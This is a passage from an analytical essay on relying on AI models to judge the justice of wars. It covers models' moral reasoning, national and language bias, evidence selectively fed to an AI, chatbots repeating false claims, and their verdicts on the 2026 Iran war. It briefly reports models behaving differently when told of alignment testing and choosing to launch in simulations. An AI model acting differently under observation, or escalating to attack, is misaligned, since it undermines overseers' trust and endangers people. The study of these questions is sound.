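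Greater capability seems to change how models reason about moral questions. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave a range of models 640 dilemmas in which a driverless car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Another AI sorted the models' reasons into consequentialist ones, such as saving more lives, and rule-based ones, such as treating everyone equally. Models that scored higher on a standard knowledge test were no more consequentialist overall, but they gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size and more rule-based reasons when the groups were the same size.

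This could be an improvement. When one group is larger, the number of lives is an obvious consideration. When the groups are the same size, the remaining consequentialist reasons include a person's future usefulness to society, which many people think should not decide who lives. But someone who thinks numbers should not settle such choices would see part of the change as a decline. Samway and colleagues suggest that larger models may rely more on rules because developers give them more safety training, in which case the change would reflect the developers' preferences. The researchers classified the models' reasons but didn't grade them, so their results can't establish that the abler models reason better.

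Samway and colleagues also found that models gave mostly rule-based reasons when they reasoned before deciding, but mostly consequentialist reasons when they explained a decision afterwards. A minister who asks a model for a verdict and then an explanation may therefore get different reasons from a minister who asks it to reason first.

### Whether a panel of models would cancel the bias

A government could consult models from several countries and follow the majority. This works best when their errors are independent. If three models are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority will be right 78 per cent of the time when they err independently, but only 70 per cent when they always make the same mistakes.

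Biases from developers differ, so a panel of models could cancel some of them. By Guey's figures, a panel of the five American and five Chinese models would average about +0.1 in English, which is almost neutral, but about −0.73 in Mandarin, nearly the same as the Chinese models' overall average. Since all 11 models moved towards China in Mandarin, no selection of them would remove the shift. Chupilkin's three models also ranked countries similarly, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.76.

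Touchent's results are less encouraging for panels. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max come from the United States, France and China, and in English all three launched in every run against an opponent that Alpha had already beaten. A panel of the three would have voted unanimously to launch, and adding Claude Opus, which never launched in that situation, would not have changed the result.

The midpoint between two governments' views is not always the right answer. In 2022, a panel evenly balanced between pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian members would have been undecided about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had no just cause. Governments would also disagree about which countries' models to include and how many from each.

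A panel of models would be more useful for showing where they disagree. Analysts could give each model the same facts in several languages, with the countries' names included, removed and swapped, and show the minister every answer instead of an average. If the verdict changed with the language, she would know not to rely on any single answer. If it stayed the same in every version, she could rule out the influence of language and names, but not a mistake that all the models share.

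### How it compares with the bias of officials

None of these experiments asked officials the questions put to the models. Touchent cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models and national security experts responded to a simulated US-China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected the models significantly, but those models are now at least two years old.

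People are not impartial about their own countries. Salnikov and colleagues cite a survey of 35 countries whose citizens overestimated their own nation's role in world history. Russia's government ordered the invasion of Ukraine and defended it, whereas the models Chupilkin tested sided with Ukraine even in Russian. How strongly they did so varied by language, but on this war they were less partisan than the officials of at least one of the countries fighting it. That is a low standard, and a government could remove this advantage by instructing a model to be patriotic.

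Bias is also easier to measure in a model than in a general. Researchers can ask a model the same question 64 times, or swap Russia and Ukraine in the question, and it won't remember the earlier version. But people expect a general to favour his own country and can allow for it. A minister who reads a model's answer in Mandarin cannot see that part of it may come from state-scripted articles. If several ministries use the same model, they may all make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation.

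## When states control what the AI is told

A model with no national bias could still misjudge a war, because the government that wants to fight usually chooses much of the evidence. Officials in a defence ministry can mislead its AI without forging anything, just by leaving some reports out of the files it reads. Governments have justified wars with false claims, as the United States did over the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964 and Iraqi weapons in 2003.

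### Four reports out of ten

Suppose that, before any reports arrive, there is a 20 per cent chance that a neighbouring state is about to attack. Each report has a 70 per cent chance of pointing to an attack if one is coming and a 30 per cent chance if not, and the reports are independent. The ministry has ten reports, six of which point away from an attack, but officials give the AI only the four that point to one.

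The calculation is easiest with odds. A 20 per cent chance equals odds of 0.25 (1 to 4). Each alarming report multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each reassuring report multiplies them by 3/7.

- If the AI takes the four alarming reports to be all there are, the odds are 0.25 × (7/3)⁴ = 7.4, a probability of 88 per cent.
- With all ten reports, four of the reassuring ones cancel the alarming ones and two are left over. The odds are 0.25 × (3/7)² = 0.046, a probability of about 4 per cent.

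The AI's arithmetic is correct when it answers 88 per cent, and a cleverer model that also assumed the four reports were the full set would give the same answer. To reach 4 per cent without seeing the other six, either model would have to know that officials held them back because they were not alarming. It could then count each one as reassuring without reading it.

The right answer depends on how the officials chose the reports:

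| What the AI knows about the four alarming reports | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| No other reports exist | 88% |
| Officials picked them at random from ten | 88% |
| Officials picked the four most alarming of ten, and some of the others may be alarming too | 41% |
| All four repeat a single source, and no other reports exist | 37% |
| They are the only alarming reports out of ten | 4% |

The total number of reports matters as much as the rule officials use to choose which ones to show. If they show every alarming report and hide the rest, the four reports imply a 58 per cent chance of an attack when there are six reports in all, and 37 per cent when there are seven.

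Current models seem able to do this kind of calculation. In the 2026 study *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, models estimated probabilities from the contents of urns, a coloured chip and another person's report. They combined the stated evidence correctly, to within rounding, in nine of ten configurations.

An older experiment suggests that a model may also give too much weight to the evidence it is shown. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) took a model that strongly believed a hypothesis and gave it 25 facts supporting the hypothesis and 25 contradicting it. The model's confidence fell to 0.51, as if it had started with no opinion. A formal calculation that included its earlier belief gave 0.74. If an AI ignored the 20 per cent starting point in the same way and started from 50 per cent instead, it would conclude from the four reports that the chance of an attack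 was 97 per cent.

### Why suspicion is not enough

Economists have an argument that seems to solve the problem. Suppose everyone knows that a state has ten reports, which it can hide but not forge. A state with nine alarming reports would show all nine to avoid being mistaken for a state with eight. A state with eight would show all eight for the same reason, and so on down. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) explains that hiding evidence is pointless when the receiver assumes the worst about whatever is missing.

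But the receiver often doesn't know how much evidence exists. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, describes a firm that could publish so many figures that investors can never be sure they have seen all the relevant ones. An intelligence service has the same advantage over anyone who reads its reports.

The argument can also fail when the receiver has only a few options, according to *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022). Suppose each state has ten reports, and its cabinet will go to war if the AI puts the chance of an attack above 50 per cent. A state with eight alarming reports can get approval without showing them all. If every state with at least five alarming reports shows exactly five, the AI can infer only that there are five or more, so it puts the chance of an attack at 61 per cent. A state with exactly five would then get approval for war, although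 its ten reports together put the chance at 20 per cent.

Secrecy makes the selection harder to detect because governments also have honest reasons to withhold reports. The number of reports may reveal how many informants an agency has, and a reassuring report may come from the same informant as an alarming one. If the AI assumed that every missing report was reassuring, it would reject true warnings along with false ones. The American warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine were correct, though outsiders could check only part of the evidence.

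### How easily models accept false claims

Tests with planted or mistaken news stories show how models respond when most of the available material is wrong. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, people online claimed that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. Six days later, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked 11 chatbots about the claim. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports that six of them repeated it as fact.

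The claim came from a misread screenshot of the flight-tracking site Flightradar24. The site's flight history showed that none of the flights had entered Iranian airspace, and the airline confirmed this. But established newspapers had repeated the story, so a chatbot that searched the web would have found apparently reliable support for it. If true, the story would have been evidence that China was supporting Iran in the war.

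Newer systems do better on some tests. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions in July 2026 based on 15 falsehoods spread by Russia, China or Iran. The chatbots corrected the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search engines. For example, all six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

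The wording of a question can greatly affect whether an AI repeats false claims. Blachez (2026), in *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, tested the free version of a French chatbot on ten false claims about the 2026 Iran war. In English, the chatbot repeated one of the ten when asked neutrally, six when the question assumed the claim was true, and eight when the user asked for material to spread the claim. A minister who asks when the enemy will attack, instead of whether it will, is also assuming that the claim is true.

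One of Le Chat's errors concerned facts that matter in judging a war. When asked which Iranian force had struck an Israeli military satellite centre, it answered that it was either Iran's Revolutionary Guards or Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Hezbollah had carried out the strike, but the target was a civilian facility owned by a Luxembourg company. Le Chat's answer did not correct the question's false description of the target.

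Better reasoning would not prevent most such errors. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) reports a February 2026 test in which six chatbots were asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. The best systems answered more than 90 per cent correctly. Over 70 per cent of errors occurred because a chatbot had not found the right source, and when it found one, it nearly always answered correctly. But when the questions contained a subtle false premise, models that had scored 88 to 96 per cent fell to between 19 and 70 per cent.

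A ministry could protect its AI from planted websites by cutting it off from the internet. The French armed forces ministry told NewsGuard that its customised version of Le Chat has no internet access. But a ministry that does this decides everything the model learns about recent events. In the BBC test, models without web search answered only 51 to 61 per cent of questions correctly, and the ministry would have to fill that gap from its own files.

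States can also influence what a model treats as the law. Deeks and Hollis (2025) warn in *Large Language Models and International Law* that a model might mistake many claims about a rule of customary law for proof that the rule exists. A government that wanted preventive war to look lawful would then have a reason to publish many documents saying it is. These documents would bias the AI's legal standard, so it could reach the wrong legal verdict even if it had every intelligence report.

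### Verdicts on the 2026 war with Iran

On 30 March 2026, a month into the war, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that its objectives were exactly those President Trump had announced on the first night. A war's aims matter in judging whether its intention is right and whether it can succeed. Grok, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT gave four different answers when checking Rubio's claim, according to Fast Company's *4 AI chatbots tried to fact-check Rubio on Iran. They couldn’t agree* (2026). The claim should have been easy to check, because Trump's announcement was public. One quoted reply used Rubio's statement as evidence for itself, saying the claim was true because he had confirmed it that day.

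Chatbots may also make errors more often about this war than about other news. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports a study by the company Forum AI in which 45 per cent of answers on Iran and war powers contained at least one error, compared with 27 per cent on the economy. In one case from Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, Grok said that American assessments had found that Iran had no effective navy, air force or advanced air defences left. Public reports described those forces as degraded, not destroyed. A minister who relied on this answer would overestimate the chance that more strikes would succeed.

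Some informal polls on the website Opper illustrate how a model can reach a verdict without the facts. Each model answers a loosely worded question once and has to pick an option, so the polls are not proper experiments. In Opper's *Was Trump's 2026 war on Iran justified?*, all six models chose no, but Grok 4.1 Fast answered that the war had not happened, Gemini 3.1 Pro described it as hypothetical or fictional, and Claude Opus 4.6 could not confirm it. Gemini gave the reason that a war cannot be called justified if it has not taken place.

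The models disagreed more about whether the attack was illegal. In Opper's *Is the attack on Iran illegal?*, four said yes. Grok said no, but it was judging Israel's strikes of October 2024. Sonar Pro also said no because it had found no evidence of illegality, but its web search had returned only pages about a data format. Another Opper poll, *Is the recent us Israeli attack illegal according to international law?*, offered "maybe" as an option, and five of the six models chose it. Sonar Pro, whose search this time found legal analyses of the strikes, was the only model to call them illegal.

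Many human experts also condemned the war. Middle East Eye reported that more than 100 US-based legal experts had signed a letter calling it a violation of international law. But a model's agreement with them is little evidence of how good its judgment is if it treated the war as nonexistent.

Most of the models that voted yes or no applied the UN Charter's rule on force, usually counting an imminent attack as grounds for self-defence, so their verdict on a preventive or pre-emptive war would depend largely on whether an attack was imminent. The state that strikes first usually has the most evidence about this and the strongest reason to exaggerate the threat. The models voted without seeing any government's secret files. If officials had given them four alarming reports and no others, the same rule could have led them to approve of the war.

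Researchers studying how AI models judge the use of force have mostly avoided this problem by stipulating the facts, as Abboud and colleagues did in their scenarios about aggression. In Chupilkin's experiment on starting a war, models likewise had to accept the analysts' forecasts. Raising the chance of success from low to high increased the models' willingness to fight by 1.14 standard deviations, more than any other factor. A government that wanted a model's approval would therefore gain most by exaggerating its chance of winning.

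### Raw intelligence and open sources

The most direct remedy is to let the AI read all the raw intelligence. In the invented example, this would lower its estimate from 88 to 4 per cent. Full access could also correct honest mistakes, such as Britain's misfiled reports on the Ukrainian army.

Even an AI with access to every file would have incomplete evidence, because agencies collect more information on the questions ministers ask. If ministers ask for signs of an attack, agencies may not have looked for signs of restraint. The files may also be out of date. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* discusses an American strike on an Iranian school that officials reportedly authorised because of outdated information.

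An AI that reads the whole file might still give too much weight to the alarming parts. In a pilot with two stories, *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) found that models tended to notice striking grounds for suspicion and overlook less obvious evidence of innocence. The order of the evidence can matter too. In the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models became much less likely to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence, although the order should make no difference. Analysts could test for this by shuffling the reports and asking the AI again.

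Independent sources help because the state does not choose what they show. Suppose commercial satellites would show fuel trucks near the border in 90 per cent of cases where an attack is coming and 10 per cent of cases where it is not. If the AI has seen only the four alarming reports and the images show no trucks, its estimate of the chance of an attack should fall from 88 to 45 per cent. The images can cast doubt on the case for war without revealing anything about the six hidden reports.

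But images show equipment better than intentions. Before the invasion of Ukraine, people who knew about the Russian build-up still disagreed about whether Putin would use it. Open sources can also mislead. The false story about the Chinese plane began with a real flight-tracking site, and people corrected it by checking the original flight history and contacting the airline. An AI therefore needs access to the underlying records, not just articles about them. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a similar result for fact-checking in general. Extra reasoning raised models' scores by only 0.06. Carefully chosen evidence helped much more, but in a dispute about war someone has to choose it.

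### Reporting what is missing

A government could withhold some reports from the AI and still tell it how it chose the rest. In the example, it would only need to say, "There are ten reports, and these are the only ones that point to an attack." The AI could then answer 4 per cent without reading the other six. A law could require officials to supply such a statement with every file, along with the number of independent sources.

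Officials who want a war might lie in the statement, so someone outside the ministry would have to check it. A judge or a legislator with security clearance could count the reports and read a sample of those left out. This is easier than judging the whole case for war, though the checker would still depend on the agency to hand over every report.

Even without such a statement, the AI can say how much its answer depends on which reports it was given. It could report an 88 per cent chance of an attack if the four reports are the full set, and 4 per cent if six reassuring reports are missing. A minister would then know to ask whether any reports were left out. If the AI gives only the 88 per cent figure, the minister may take it as an assessment of the danger, although it is based only on the reports in the file.

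### Withholding a verdict

The AI might do better to give no verdict when the missing evidence could change the decision. Suppose the cabinet will go to war if the chance of an attack is above 50 per cent, and officials have shown the AI every alarming report. The chance is above 50 per cent if there are six reports in total, but below 50 per cent if there are seven. An AI that can't tell how many reports there are has no basis for saying that the evidence meets the cabinet's standard.

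Withholding an answer can prevent a mistake. When NPR (2025) asked chatbots about an image supposedly from that year's Israel–Iran war, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said it came from elsewhere but linked it to the wrong military operations. Claude avoided this error by saying it could not authenticate the image, though a correct answer would have been more useful.

Chatbots now refuse less often, at least on news. NewsGuard found that they declined to answer 31 per cent of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained access to live web search. By then, the leading models repeated false claims 35 per cent of the time. NewsGuard counts both refusals and false claims as failures. That is reasonable for a news service, but a ministry that scored its AI the same way would encourage it to guess about wars.

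Waiting for better evidence is dangerous if an attack really is coming. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that some chatbots corrected false claims days later, often by citing Full Fact's articles. A government under threat may have only hours to decide. An AI that refused to answer until the evidence was complete would also be useless in most crises, because some evidence is always missing. The AI would be more useful if it withheld its verdict on the war but still gave its range of forecasts and named the report or satellite image that would narrow that range most.

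### When outsiders cannot check the AI

If a state instead gives the AI more secret evidence, the AI could have far more information than the public and be right about the threat, but nobody outside the government could check its reasons. Such access is already plausible. Erskine and Miller note that Palantir, the data company that partnered with Anthropic in a 2024 defence agreement, said the deal would improve intelligence analysis and help officials make decisions.

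If an AI judged a war using secret information, soldiers would be in much the same position as the subjects of Vitoria's prince, who did not always hear his reasons for war. But the government could now cite the AI's accuracy as well as its own authority. That accuracy might have been measured on years of ordinary forecasts, which would be poor evidence of how well the AI judges a file that officials selected for this particular war. Officials could also change the verdict through the AI's instructions. In Chupilkin's experiment, the sentence about alignment testing cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's average willingness to start a war from 27 to almost zero, and a government could add a sentence meant to raise it.

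The government might select which AI verdicts to publish, as well as which reports to show the AI. If it consulted ten systems that each had an independent 30 per cent chance of wrongly calling an attack imminent, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one would do so. Ministers could publish that verdict and keep the other nine secret. Citizens would need to know how many systems the government had consulted, just as the AI needed to know how many reports there were.

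Part of the analysis could still be public. A government could run one AI on open sources, publish its instructions and evidence, and let anyone repeat the analysis. A second AI could read the secret files under the supervision of cleared inspectors, including some from opposition parties. If the first AI put the chance of an attack at 15 per cent and the second put it at 90, citizens would know that the case for war depended mainly on evidence they could not see, although they could not tell which estimate was right. The inspectors would know which files to examine first.
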